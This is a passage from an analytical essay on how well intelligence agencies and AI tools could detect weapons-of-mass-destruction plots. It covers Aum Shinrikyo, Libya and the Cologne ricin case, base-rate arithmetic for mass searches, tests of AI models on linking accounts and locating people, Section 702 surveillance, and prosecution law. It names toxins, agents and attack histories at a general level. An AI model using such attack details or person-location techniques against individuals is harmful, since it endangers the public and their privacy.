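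The commission found no sign that agencies had distorted the evidence to please politicians, although 7% of analysts at the CIA's weapons centre said in a survey that they had experienced or seen a judgement changed to suit a customer. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians, so a false finding about a weapons programme can do more harm than many real programmes.

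### Slow action: Aum Shinrikyo

Japanese police had good evidence against the cult Aum Shinrikyo but acted too late. The cult recruited scientists to make chemical and biological weapons, and its serious crimes dated back to 1989. In November of that year, a lawyer who represented its opponents disappeared with his wife and baby son, and an Aum badge turned up at their home.

On the night of 27 June 1994, members of the Aum Supreme Truth cult released the nerve agent sarin from a truck in the city of Matsumoto. Their targets were three judges who were due to rule in a land dispute involving the cult. The gas killed eight people, and local police at first suspected a resident who kept chemicals at home. Within about a month, however, they had traced purchases of sarin ingredients to one of the cult's front companies, according to journalist Mark Schreiber's *Could the Aum Supreme Truth’s deadly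 attack on the Tokyo subway have been averted?* (2026). In July, strong-smelling fumes spread from the cult's compound near Mount Fuji and reportedly killed nearby plants. Police went to the compound but left when the cult refused to let them in.

In October a detective posing as a hiker took soil samples around the compound, and on 16 November the national police laboratory found sarin residue in them. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of a 2025 book by Takashi Kakimi, who oversaw the investigation, explains why the police did not raid the compound then. Senior officers feared for their men, who lacked protective clothing. They also wanted to use Tokyo's elite investigators, but only three other regional forces had jurisdiction, because Aum had committed no known crime in the capital. In February 1995 members kidnapped and killed a man in Tokyo, which gave the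 Tokyo force jurisdiction, and the police set the raid for 22 March.

Two days before that date, the cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring more than 5,800. The Japanese Ministry of Justice's *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* describes the attack as an attempt to prevent a raid that the cult's leaders expected because of press reports. A national newspaper had reported the soil result on its front page on New Year's Day. One of the six followers who served in the Tokyo police may also have warned the cult.

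Better data analysis might have saved some weeks. Different police forces knew about the chemical purchases, the complaint about fumes and the list of victims, and software could have connected these during the summer. But the police had the decisive laboratory result four months before the subway attack, and faster analysis would not have supplied protective suits or settled who had jurisdiction. In January 1995 the American weapons specialist Kyle Olson, who had no access to police files, argued in a Japanese magazine that terrorists had carried out the Matsumoto attack and warned that the Tokyo subway was vulnerable.

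Intelligence agencies outside Japan had hardly noticed Aum. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) found that no American law-enforcement or intelligence agency had considered the cult dangerous, although it had more than $1 billion in assets and had bought technology in the United States. The subcommittee's investigators suggested that intelligence agencies were concentrating on states. Some American companies became suspicious and did not complete sales to the cult, while others asked no useful questions.

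Even lax policing hindered Aum Shinrikyo's weapons work. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reports that the cult dismantled its sarin truck soon after the Matsumoto attack, apparently because it feared that the complaint about the smell would bring the police back. Without the truck, members in Tokyo had to puncture plastic bags of sarin with umbrellas. Experts told the investigators that purer sarin and a better way of spreading it could have killed tens of thousands. The think tank CNAS (2011), whose researchers interviewed former members, also found that policing was very lax but that occasional police attention made the cult pause its weapons work.

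### Programmes found in time: Libya and Cologne

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had helped Pakistan build its bomb, ran a network that sold centrifuge technology and weapon designs to other countries. US intelligence penetrated the network and knew by 2000 that it was shipping centrifuge technology to Libya. In 2003 agencies detected one of these cargoes aboard a ship, the BBC China, and Western governments seized the cargo. That December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and admit inspectors. The 2005 commission regards the seizure as a critical factor in that decision and calls the Libyan case mostly a success. The seizure came too late to stop Khan's sales to Iran and North Korea.

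The inspections also showed where the agencies had been wrong. They had a fairly accurate list of Libya's nuclear equipment, but they thought Libya might produce enough uranium for a warhead as early as 2007, which proved unrealistic. They estimated that Libya had made up to 100 tonnes of mustard agent, but it declared about 24. They also expected a small biological programme, but inspectors found no evidence of one, and every suspect site they visited had a legitimate civilian use.

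The commission thinks analysts confused buying parts with being able to make them work, partly because much of their information was about purchases. AI could make that mistake more common, because a system that reads every invoice and customs form might give an agency a detailed list of what a country has bought but little idea of whether its engineers can use it. In Libya the decisive information came from inside the supply network. Better software might have helped to trace front companies and ships sooner, but it could hardly have replaced that inside access.

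An online shopping order played a similar part in Cologne in 2018. That May, Sief Allah H., a Tunisian living in the city, bought at least 1,000 castor beans, the source of the poison ricin, and an electric coffee grinder. German police had first noticed him in December 2017, when he reported a lost passport. They suspected he wanted a new one to hide travel to a war zone, and he had in fact tried twice that autumn to reach Syria. A member of the public also reported him as a likely supporter of Islamic State.

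A foreign agency spotted the order and told the Germans. The Jamestown Foundation's *Foiled Ricin Plot Raises Specter of ‘More Sophisticated’ IS-inspired Attacks* attributes the tip to an American service, while another account credits the British. The Germans then tapped the suspect's phone and watched him day and night. They arrested him on 12 June and found 84 milligrams of ricin and 3,150 beans. The Investigative Project on Terrorism, a US campaign group, reports that he was later convicted.

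AI seems most likely to help agencies in cases like this. Castor beans are legal to buy, but software can match an order for them to a name in a terrorism file almost instantly, if an agency may lawfully see both records. Sief Allah H. also allegedly got advice on ricin and explosives from Islamic State contacts over the messaging app Telegram. An open model could have given him such advice without those messages, but he would still have had to order the beans.

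### Recent plots and AI

Indian prosecutors have alleged AI use in a more recent attack. In November 2025 a bomb exploded in Delhi, shortly after police had arrested several suspected members of the group and seized a large store of explosive material. According to CSIS, India's National Investigation Agency alleged in a May 2026 charge sheet that the main accused, who had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make an improvised rocket. These are allegations, not court findings. ChatGPT is a closed model, so OpenAI may have had a record of the questions, but CSIS does not report whether the company noticed them.

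The police had found part of this plot before the explosion, so this looks more like a shortage of time than a complete failure to collect intelligence. An alert from OpenAI might have helped them if it had arrived early and named the right person. If he had used an open model on his own computer, there would have been no alert, though investigators could still have found his questions afterwards if he had saved them.

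Also in 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor who was carrying castor bean mash suitable for making ricin and who had alleged links to Islamic State's Afghan branch. As in Cologne, the authorities caught him when he was already handling materials, a stage at which it matters less where he learned what to do.

Militants seem to have begun using AI more widely. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram and found, in research published in July 2026, that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Islamic State members had come to train them in person. Trainers have to travel and meet people, so even a group that uses AI offline may expose itself while learning how to use it.

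### What the record leaves out

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often agencies succeed, because they exclude programmes that no one has discovered, some of which may still be running. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas as saying that outsiders do not know what has been happening inside three Russian military biological sites. The Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* reports that the 2005 commission considered US intelligence on North Korea and Iran not much better than it had been on Iraq.

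Foiled plots make detection look more reliable than it is, because careless people are easier to catch than discreet ones. In January 2003 British police raided a flat in London and found 22 castor beans and a recipe for ricin. A court convicted one man of conspiracy, but the other suspects were acquitted or never stood trial. Sief Allah H. got much further, but he too drew attention through his travel, contacts and purchases.

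Secrecy makes the public record understate agencies' successes. Governments hold public inquiries into disasters but often classify successes, so agencies may have stopped programmes that outsiders have never heard of. Much about how agencies penetrated the Khan network is still secret.

Libya, Iraq and Afghanistan provide better evidence than foiled plots because investigators could later visit the sites and check the agencies' judgements. US agencies were roughly right about Libya's nuclear equipment, reported weapons that Iraq did not have, and underestimated al-Qaeda's biological work in Afghanistan. A system that simply raised more alarms would therefore have corrected some of these errors and worsened others. But these are only three cases, and in all of them war or diplomacy had opened the sites to outsiders.

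### States and small groups

States generally leave more evidence than small groups do, but the type of weapon seems to matter as much as the size of the programme. Libya had to import centrifuge technology through a network that an agency could penetrate. The Soviet biological programme was far larger, but it could use domestic institutes with a civilian purpose, and agencies badly misjudged its scale until an insider defected. AI would probably help agencies more with a programme like Libya's, which leaves evidence at foreign companies, ports and banks.

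Small groups have less power to hide evidence, and ordinary people often notice it first. In Japan the evidence came from families, neighbours and chemical sellers, and in Cologne it came partly from a public hotline. Local police may therefore have the most important clue without recognising it, and AI could help with that analysis. Stricter customer checks by suppliers would also give police more evidence.

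Aum may be a misleading model for future groups. It was rich and conspicuous, and it made many mistakes over several years. NTI observes that its biological programme failed despite its scientists and money. According to CNAS, a member once fell into a vat that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin and showed no sign of illness. A group with better advice might make fewer such mistakes. However, expertise was not the only obstacle for past groups. Islamic State controlled a population larger than New York City's but made only weak mustard gas.

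The cases give little reason to expect that an agency would find a careful individual who has no extremist contacts and buys nothing unusual. They also include few examples of such a person succeeding. Ivins comes closest, if the FBI was right about him, but he had decades of training, a government laboratory and lawful access to anthrax. An open model could supply some of the knowledge, but not the laboratory or the anthrax.

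## Whether AI can pick out a few plots in very large data

Most of the small groups in the historical record gave themselves away through a contact, a purchase or a neighbour's complaint. A more careful person might avoid these and still appear in the phone, travel and shopping records that companies and governments keep on everyone. AI can read far more of those records than human analysts can. But almost everyone in them is innocent, so a search covering a whole country will wrongly flag a great many people even if its error rate is low.

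### Why most flags would be wrong

How far an investigator can trust such a search depends on three numbers. The base rate is the share of people in the records who really are plotting. Sensitivity is the share of plotters whom the software flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent people whom it flags by mistake. Together they give the share of flags that are correct:

(base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)]

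Suppose an agency searches the records of 300 million people, 100 of whom are plotting to build a weapon. Its software flags 99% of the plotters and 0.1% of the innocent people. These figures are invented and probably overstate the accuracy of real software. The agency would get 99 correct flags and about 300,000 false ones, so about one flag in 3,000 would be correct.

The search would still be better than picking people at random, when each person picked would have a one-in-three-million chance of being a plotter. But no agency could properly investigate 300,000 people. A more sensitive search would barely help, since it could find only one more plotter. For half the people flagged to be plotters, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in three million.

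An agency could make the software stricter. If it flagged only one innocent person in 100,000 but missed half the plotters, it would produce 50 correct flags and 3,000 false ones, so 1.6% would be correct. Investigators could handle a list of that length, but the other 50 plotters would not be on it. The result also depends on how many plotters there are. With ten instead of 100, about one flag in 30,000 from the original search would be correct.

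Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, used similar arithmetic to argue that governments should not search whole populations for terrorists. Jonas was a chief scientist at IBM, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They compared the problem to screening all Americans for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A test that detected 99% of cases and wrongly flagged 1% of healthy people would find 297,000 patients but also send nearly three million healthy people for a biopsy. Companies tolerate worse error rates when they use data to decide who to send advertisements to, because each mistake costs about a dollar, whereas a mistaken terrorism investigation takes up officers' time and intrudes on someone's life.

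### Narrower searches and second tests

An agency can improve these odds by searching fewer people. Suppose a supplier of sensitive equipment has 50,000 customers, five of whom are plotters. The agency uses a worse test than before, with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. It then runs a second test of the same quality on everyone the first test flagged.

| | Whole population | Supplier's customers, one test | Supplier's customers, two independent tests |
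|---|---|---|---|
| People searched | 300 million | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Plotters among them | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Plotters flagged, on average | 99 | 4.5 | About 4 |
| Innocent people flagged | About 300,000 | About 500 | About 5 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.03% | 0.9% | 45% |

The weaker test does about 27 times better on the supplier's customers than the stronger one does on the whole population, because plotters are 300 times more common among those customers. After the second test, investigators have about nine people to look into, four of them plotters. However, each test misses some plotters, so together they miss about one in five, as well as any who bought from a different supplier. Five plotters among one company's customers is a pessimistic guess. If there were only one, about 14% of the flags would be correct after both tests, and the list would still be useful.

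The 45% figure assumes that the two tests are independent, meaning that the second test is no more likely to flag an innocent customer whom the first test flagged than any other innocent customer. Two AI models reading the same file are not independent in this way. If the first model flags a new company because it has no website and has its laboratory equipment delivered to a private house, a second model probably will too, because it is given the same facts and was trained on much of the same text. If the second model repeated 80% of the false flags and all the correct ones, about 400 innocent customers would remain on the list and only about 1% of the flags would be correct.

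A human analyst who reads the same file may make the same mistake as the model, especially after seeing its conclusion. A second test is better if it gathers new information, for example through a call to the university where the customer claims to work or a visit by an inspector. A well-run front company might still pass both tests. American analysts made a related error over Iraq, when several reports seemed to support one another but depended on a single source.

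### How well models link accounts and locate people

An agency with a list of flags has to identify the people behind them, find their other accounts and learn where they live. Anthropic tested models on such work in September 2026, alongside its drone tests. In the first exercise, models read simulated posts and messages from four social media and messaging services. They had to match accounts belonging to the same person and sort the people into categories, such as those of interest to an investigation and those in the background. The 200 tasks involved two fictional protest movements, in Mexico City and Kolkata.

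Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's closed models, did best at both. The open model Kimi K3 linked accounts about as well as the leading closed models on the easy and medium tasks, but fell behind when the data contained more irrelevant material and people hid their connections better. An agency looking for a careful plotter would face those harder conditions. Anthropic had a model write the posts, and some of the phrasing was repetitive and artificial, so it treats the scores as a comparison between models, not as a measure of how they would do on real data.

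The other two exercises used real data. In one, models had to say where a photograph was taken, using only what was visible in it. In the other, they had to find a person's home from a week of that person's posts in a 2010 collection of tweets, with the help of a search tool. Anthropic checked that the models had not memorised the answers to the second exercise.

| Model | Typical error, photographs | Photographs placed within 1 km | Typical error, home location from posts |
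|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |

The best players of GeoGuessr, an online game about locating street scenes, typically miss by about 151 km. They play with different pictures and can look around the scene, so the comparison is approximate.

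A typical error of 20 km is small enough to identify a city but not a house. At least one of the six models in the text exercise reliably placed 135 people (8%) within a kilometre of home. Most of these people had named a street, a venue or a university hall. Another 17 revealed their location less directly, through slang, local sports teams or transport lines. Anthropic thinks the remaining 23 were mostly lucky guesses, in which a model chose the centre of a city and the person happened to live nearby. An agency would not know which of its own results were lucky. However, Anthropic restricted the models' searches to protect people's privacy, and expects they would do better without those limits.

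Models also sometimes made the same mistake in the exercises. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both connected a photograph of a pub in Cape Town with a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand, though Sonnet 5 settled on Wellington and Opus 5 on Melbourne. In the text exercise, two other models noticed a grandmother's surname in a memorial post and searched for the family's records. Both placed the person about 90 km from their actual home. These are only anecdotes, but they show how one misleading clue can affect two readings of the same material.

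### Reviewing 300,000 flags

AI's clearest advantage in these tests was speed. A typical file in the account-linking exercise was about 37,000 words long. A person would need about two and a half hours to read it and much longer to analyse it. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to read one and produce a complete assessment.

If every false flag in the national search came with a file of that length, people would need 750,000 hours to read them all, the work of more than 400 full-time analysts for a year. The model would need 55,000 hours, but a thousand copies running at once would finish in a little over two days. An agency with enough computing power could therefore carry out a review that no agency would have attempted by hand.

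The agency would still examine the same number of innocent people. It would have to gather 37,000 words about each of them, some from private messages. A model might then clear 99% of them and leave 3,000 for human analysts, who could read those files in about 7,500 hours. But the agency would have investigated the other 297,000 people too. If the model relied on the same records that produced the flags, it might also clear some real plotters and keep many people who merely looked odd.

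An agency may also be tempted to lower its threshold for flagging if reviewing each flag takes 11 minutes of computing rather than hours of an analyst's time. Managers would have less reason to keep the list short, and could accept several million flags in the hope of catching one more plotter.

### Too few plots to learn from

Jonas and Harper's other main objection is that governments have too few examples of real plots. Banks can train software to recognise credit card fraud because they see many thousands of confirmed cases a year. Major terrorist attacks happen every few years, and each differs from the last. Secret weapons programmes are rarer still. An agency could instead look for anything unusual, but most unusual people are harmless, and a plotter may behave normally.

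Jonas and Harper illustrate this with an experiment by Hank Asher, owner of the data company Seisint. Soon after the September 11 attacks, Asher searched American records for possible terrorists, using criteria that included ethnicity and religion. The search first produced 32,000 names, and Asher eventually made a list of the 1,200 people he considered most dangerous. Five of them were among the 19 hijackers. They stress that more than 99% of the list was wrong even though Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks and how.

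One correct name in 240 is far better than chance, and the FBI could have checked all 1,200 people on the list, so it would have been extremely valuable a month before the attacks. But Asher chose his criteria with the hijackers in mind, so the result shows only that software can find people who resemble known attackers. The same criteria would have been useless against Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters that autumn, or against Aum Shinrikyo.

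The objection about training is weaker for current AI models than for the software Jonas and Harper wrote about. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about chemistry, business and past weapons programmes, so, unlike that software, it can look for signs of weapons work without thousands of labelled cases (records confirmed as guilty or innocent). For example, it may detect that a company's purchases make no sense for the product it claims to sell.

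The shortage of cases still makes it hard to know how well a model works. If it flagged nine out of ten past plots, the true share it would catch could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Those ten would also be plots that had been discovered, and their members were probably more careless than average. The false-positive rate is easier to estimate, because an agency has data on many innocent people and can check a sample of the people the model flags.

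In Senate testimony in January 2007, Taipale (2007) disputed Jonas and Harper's 2006 conclusion and argued that counter-terrorism needs predictive tools. He thought the usual privacy controls would keep working if the tools were suitably designed, including with audit records that nobody could alter. Good audit records would help an agency find out how often its flags were right, but they would not solve the problem that plots are rare.

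### What agencies say they use AI for

US agencies have experimented with this kind of search for decades. In 2004 government auditors counted 14 planned or active data-mining programmes for intelligence or counter-terrorism, ten of which used personal information. Congress had stopped funding the best-known project, the Pentagon's Total Information Awareness, in 2003 because of privacy concerns. According to a 2006 press report that Jonas and Harper cite, some of its research moved to a group linked to the NSA.

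Agencies are now adopting AI much more widely. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that ordered agencies to buy AI faster and work more closely with technology companies. The NSA planned to reorganise from October to January 2027 and create a new centre for AI. The CIA has reorganised its technology offices, partly to make better use of the data it already has, according to *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (SC Media, 2026).

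These announcements concern staff, contracts and data systems. None describes a tool for finding weapons programmes or gives a sensitivity or false-positive rate that an outsider could put into the formula. Agencies may well have such tools and keep them secret. AI clearly does well at tasks such as translation, transcription and matching names across databases. These tasks do not require predicting who is dangerous, so the rarity of plots matters much less for them.

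The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has said that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach to new technology and will correct its course as it goes (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). Correcting course works well for translation, where a linguist can spot an error the same day. Feedback is much slower in a search for weapons builders. Investigators learn about false alarms when they clear the people flagged, but they may not learn that the software missed a plot until somebody carries it out.

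### Starting from a known suspect

Jonas and Harper supported searches of large databases that begin with a known suspect and follow that person's connections. They argued that such a search might have stopped the September 11 attacks. The CIA knew of two of the future hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, from a meeting of terrorists in Malaysia in January 2000. Both men later got California driving licences in their own names, and al-Hazmi was in the San Diego telephone directory. Several other hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers or payment cards with one another or with these two.

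The FBI began looking for the two men in late August 2001. It assigned one agent, who had never handled a counter-terrorism lead and had 30 days to open a case. Software could have found the licences, the phone listing and many of the shared details in minutes. A search that starts from known terrorists avoids most of the base-rate problem, because their flatmates are far more likely to be plotters than random members of the public are.

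The NSA later built a very large database for searches of this kind. From 2001 it collected records of nearly all calls handled by certain American phone companies, including the numbers, times and durations but not what people said. Analysts needed reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism before they could search for it. They could then look at every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and every number one step further out. If each phone had been in contact with 100 others and none overlapped, two steps from one suspect would take in about 10,000 numbers, and three steps about a million.

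The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, examined this one with access to classified evidence. Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine, Chairman, Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, told Congress that the board had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. The board also knew of no case in which the records had directly helped to discover a previously unknown plot. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

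The records had been useful in smaller ways, giving investigators more leads about the contacts of known suspects and helping to show that some foreign plots had no American members. The FBI could usually get the leads by other means. The board recommended ending the programme, and Congress did so in 2015. Medine quoted the 9/11 Commission's principle that a government should have to show that such a power "actually materially enhances security".

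A defender of bulk collection could reply that seven years of evidence is too little, because if serious plots are rare, a database could be worth having and still not stop one in that time. But that argument would justify keeping almost any database. A defender could also point out that analysts had no modern AI to help them interpret the records, but it is unclear how better software would have helped when the FBI could already get the important records of a known suspect.

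### The agencies' strongest case

The evidence is better for Section 702, a US law that lets agencies collect the messages of selected foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. PCLOB reviewed its use in 2014 and found it valuable. In about 30 of the cases the board examined, information collected under the law provided the first lead to unknown terrorists or plots, and in about 20 it supported an existing investigation. These cases led to well over 100 arrests.

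In September 2009, for example, the NSA was reading the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to him, urgently asking how to mix an explosive. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver and was planning to bomb the New York subway within days. Agents followed him to New York, and he later pleaded guilty. The NSA would have had no email to intercept if Zazi had asked an open model instead.

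Section 702 has also helped against weapons programmes. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) cites Ratcliffe's testimony that Section 702 was responsible for 70% of the CIA's successes in stopping the spread of advanced weapons. In the second half of the 2025 financial year, 93% of one type of FBI report on weapons development and proliferation relied on Section 702. In one case, the FBI discovered that foreign intelligence officers seeking sensitive information about weapons of mass destruction were in contact with an American who did not know who they were.

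These figures come from the agencies and cover only successes, not the programmes the agencies missed or what they could have learned by other means. The PCLOB report describes Section 702 as "responsible for" 90% of the CIA's successful interdictions of synthetic drugs, whereas the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Value of U.S. Person Queries* (2026) says that 90% of disruptions relied on it "in some way". PCLOB's staff wrote the 2026 report when the board had only one member left, and civil liberties groups questioned its independence, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The 2014 findings are stronger evidence because a full board reviewed the cases.

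Agencies' searches of this material for information about Americans are more contentious. The Brennan Center quotes PCLOB's 2023 report, which found that the FBI had struggled to show that these searches had any unique value in criminal investigations. The FBI's best reply comes from national security cases. In 2023 it stopped a potentially imminent attack on American infrastructure less than a month after first identifying the suspect and searching the collected messages for him. Agencies also say that such searches help them rule out false tips. This is a good use of a large database, because the messages can provide a second check on a lead from elsewhere.

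Section 702 is therefore good evidence for watching people an agency already has some reason to suspect, but poor evidence for searching everyone. Even so, the number of people it covers has grown from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 350,000 in 2025. AI would make it easier to read all their messages, and would be most useful for finding the one email like Zazi's. The law expired on 12 June 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that collection can continue under existing court orders, reportedly until March 2027. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that leading Democrats were still trying to renew the law in November.

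### Deception

The arithmetic so far does not account for deception by plotters, but a government running a secret programme will try to mislead anyone who looks for it. DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argue that software that recognises anomalies can also help people hide them. They focus mainly on disease surveillance, where a state might feed false data into public health systems to disguise the origin of an outbreak. It might also invent evidence to accuse a rival of breaking the treaty on biological weapons.

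False alarms could do as much damage as concealment. If an adversary created 1,000 suspicious-looking companies that did nothing illegal, investigators would have 1,000 more flags to check and less time for the real plot. AI makes such companies easier to invent, because it can write their websites, invoices and correspondence. It also lets investigators check these details against one another faster.

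DiEuliis and colleagues recommend testing surveillance systems against people who are trying to fool them, and combining evidence from intercepted messages, supply chains and environmental samples. They offer arguments but no experiments, so the size of the danger from such deception is uncertain. Combining sources is sound advice because a second test helps only if it adds new information. Someone who can forge a company's paperwork would find it much harder to also forge a customs officer's observations and the chemicals in a soil sample.

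A state can alter its own official records, so software that searches for anomalies may be easiest to mislead about large state programmes, which would otherwise be easier to find because of their size.

### Measuring a search with planted plots

In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Harper (2007) complained that secrecy made it hard to tell which government programmes used data mining, let alone whether it worked. That is still largely true, but an agency could measure the main numbers without publishing its methods. Authorised testers could add records of fictitious weapons projects, including front companies, purchases and messages, to copies of real databases. Analysts would not know how many projects had been added or where to look.

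About 35 planted projects would be enough to estimate a sensitivity of around 90% to within ten percentage points. They should range from careless amateurs to a well-organised state programme, because an average could hide that the software finds only the amateurs. The agency could estimate a false-positive rate of around 0.1% by running the same search on the records of 100,000 people and checking the hundred or so it flags. Old cases would make a poorer test, because a model trained on accounts of Aum Shinrikyo could use its training data, rather than the records, to identify the company that was buying the chemicals.

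The testers should also give the flagged files to a second model and count how often it repeats the first one's mistakes. If it repeats most of them, further AI reviews of the same data would waste money, and the agency would do better to hire more people to visit suppliers. A comparison team without AI would show how much the software adds to what analysts could find by following ordinary leads.

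Overseers with security clearance could check the results and publish a few totals each year, including how many people the agency flagged, investigated and found to be building a weapon. If national searches kept producing one real case in several thousand flags while searches of suppliers' customers produced one in ten, the agency would have little reason to keep searching everyone.

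## Turning a warning into an arrest, a seizure or an interdiction

Japanese police had a laboratory result linking Aum Shinrikyo to sarin four months before the cult attacked the Tokyo subway, but they failed to stop its weapons programme. Finding a programme achieves little if the warning comes too late, or if officials cannot justify acting on it to a judge or a foreign government.

### From a flag to a search

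Suppose a supplier's software flags a new company that has ordered a fermenter, a vessel for growing microbes, for delivery to a private house. The supplier tells the police. So far nobody has broken the law, because brewers, food companies and hobbyists buy fermenters too.

An officer would start with records the police can already see, such as the company register and past reports about the director. The officer would dismiss many flags at this stage, perhaps after finding that the firm makes yoghurt cultures. If doubts remained, the officer could visit the buyer and ask what the fermenter was for. An honest buyer could probably settle the matter in an afternoon, but the visit would alert a dishonest one to the police's interest, and that buyer might then destroy evidence or work faster.

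American police normally need a warrant to search the house without consent, which requires probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. Britain's *Biological Weapons Act 1974* (1974) requires "reasonable ground for suspecting" that someone has committed or is about to commit an offence under the Act, which is a lower standard. In the earlier example of a supplier with 50,000 customers, 0.9% of the flags from a single test were correct, which would satisfy neither standard. A second, independent test raised the figure to 45%, which might be enough. But a judge would want facts about this particular buyer, and would probably give little weight to a software score that the police could not explain.

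Even a reasonable suspicion can lead to years of trouble for an innocent person. Kosal (2004), in *Art or Bioterrorism?*, describes how the artist Steven Kurtz called the emergency services when his wife died, and paramedics noticed laboratory equipment in the house. Kosal thinks they were right to be suspicious. The FBI opened a bioterrorism investigation, and prosecutors eventually charged Kurtz with mail and wire fraud over $256 worth of harmless bacteria he had wanted for an art exhibit. A judge dismissed the case almost four years later, according to CAA News Today's *Charges Against Steve Kurtz Dismissed* (2008).

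### Offences that come before an attack

If police find a dangerous agent in the house, they can usually make an arrest at once. American prosecutors can bring several charges under biological weapons law. The most serious is in section 175 of the federal criminal code (U.S. Code, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons*, 2013). Section 175b is easier to prove because it concerns who has the agent, not why they want it (U.S. Code, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*). Section 229 covers chemical weapons.

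| Law | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| US section 175(a) | Developing, acquiring or possessing a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, or attempting or conspiring to | Life |
| US section 175(b) | Knowingly possessing a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies | 10 years |
| US section 175b | Possessing a listed agent without registration, or as a "restricted person" such as someone with a serious conviction | 5 years if unregistered, 10 if restricted |
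| US section 229 | Developing, acquiring or possessing a chemical weapon, or attempting or conspiring to | Any term of years; death if the crime kills someone |
| UK Biological Weapons Act, section 1 | Developing, acquiring or keeping an agent of a type and in a quantity that has no peaceful justification | Life |
| UK Terrorism Act, section 5 | Any preparation, with the intention of committing terrorism or helping someone else to | Life |

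Prosecutors often combine charges. In October 2026 a grand jury indicted an Ohio man over ricin, charging him under the biological weapons law and with possessing a toxin as a restricted person (Phillips, 2026, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*). A jury that doubted he wanted a weapon could still convict him on the second charge. For radiological devices and drones carrying explosives, American prosecutors can use separate laws on radioactive material and destructive devices.

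The buyer of the fermenter is harder to charge. The American and British possession offences cover agents, toxins and purpose-built weapons, but not ordinary laboratory equipment. Britain created the preparation offence, section 5 of the *Terrorism Act 2006*, partly to deal with such cases. The Act's explanatory notes say that a criminal attempt must go beyond preparation, and that a conspiracy needs an agreement between people. Neither fits someone who works alone and has only begun to collect supplies. Under section 5, collecting those supplies is a crime if the person intends terrorism, even without a specific plan. Prosecutors therefore have to prove less about the suspect's actions, but their burden of proving intent is no lighter.

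### Proving what the work was for

All these biological and chemical weapons laws allow legitimate science. Section 175(b) exempts "bona fide research", and the American chemical weapons law permits industrial, agricultural, medical and research uses. A suspect with a degree and a plausible project can cite these exemptions. The virologists whose chikungunya work Anthropic reported could have done so, as could most of the scientists at Biopreparat, who believed what they said about their work.

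Courts may also read the laws narrowly. Carol Anne Bond was charged under section 229 after she put a toxic chemical on the door handles and mailbox of her husband's lover. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that Congress had not meant the law to cover an ordinary assault with a skin irritant, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014). The ruling should not protect anyone planning mass murder, but defence lawyers could cite it in small cases.

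In Britain, police charged a teenager with attempting to acquire the toxin abrin. His lawyers said he had wanted to use it to kill himself, and Arms Control Law's *On suicide, riot control and ‘other peaceful purposes’ under the BTWC* (2015) discusses whether suicide could be a "peaceful purpose". Ireland has a lower threshold for some offences. Its Law Reform Commission's *Biological Weapons Act 2011* (2011) shows that a person who stores or passes on an agent can be guilty if they are reckless about whether someone intends a hostile use. That would make it easier to prosecute a middleman who doesn't ask what the agent is for.

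Prosecutors who cannot prove a hostile purpose may charge simpler crimes instead. In 2025 a Chinese researcher at the University of Michigan admitted that she had smuggled a fungus that attacks wheat and rice, and had lied to the FBI about it. The judge called the case "very strange" and sentenced her to the five months she had already served, according to Michigan Public (2025). The government then deported her. Another Chinese scientist spent three months in jail after sending badly labelled packages of worms to the same university, according to Fortune (2026). A defence lawyer said the worms were for ordinary research. Such charges can end a project quickly without establishing whether it had anything to do with weapons.

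Conversations with an AI model could be unusually good evidence of intent. Someone who asks how many people a device would kill cannot easily claim an innocent purpose. But if the suspect ran an open model offline at home, police may never recover the question, so offline AI can weaken a later prosecution as well as hide the plot.

### Secret intelligence in court

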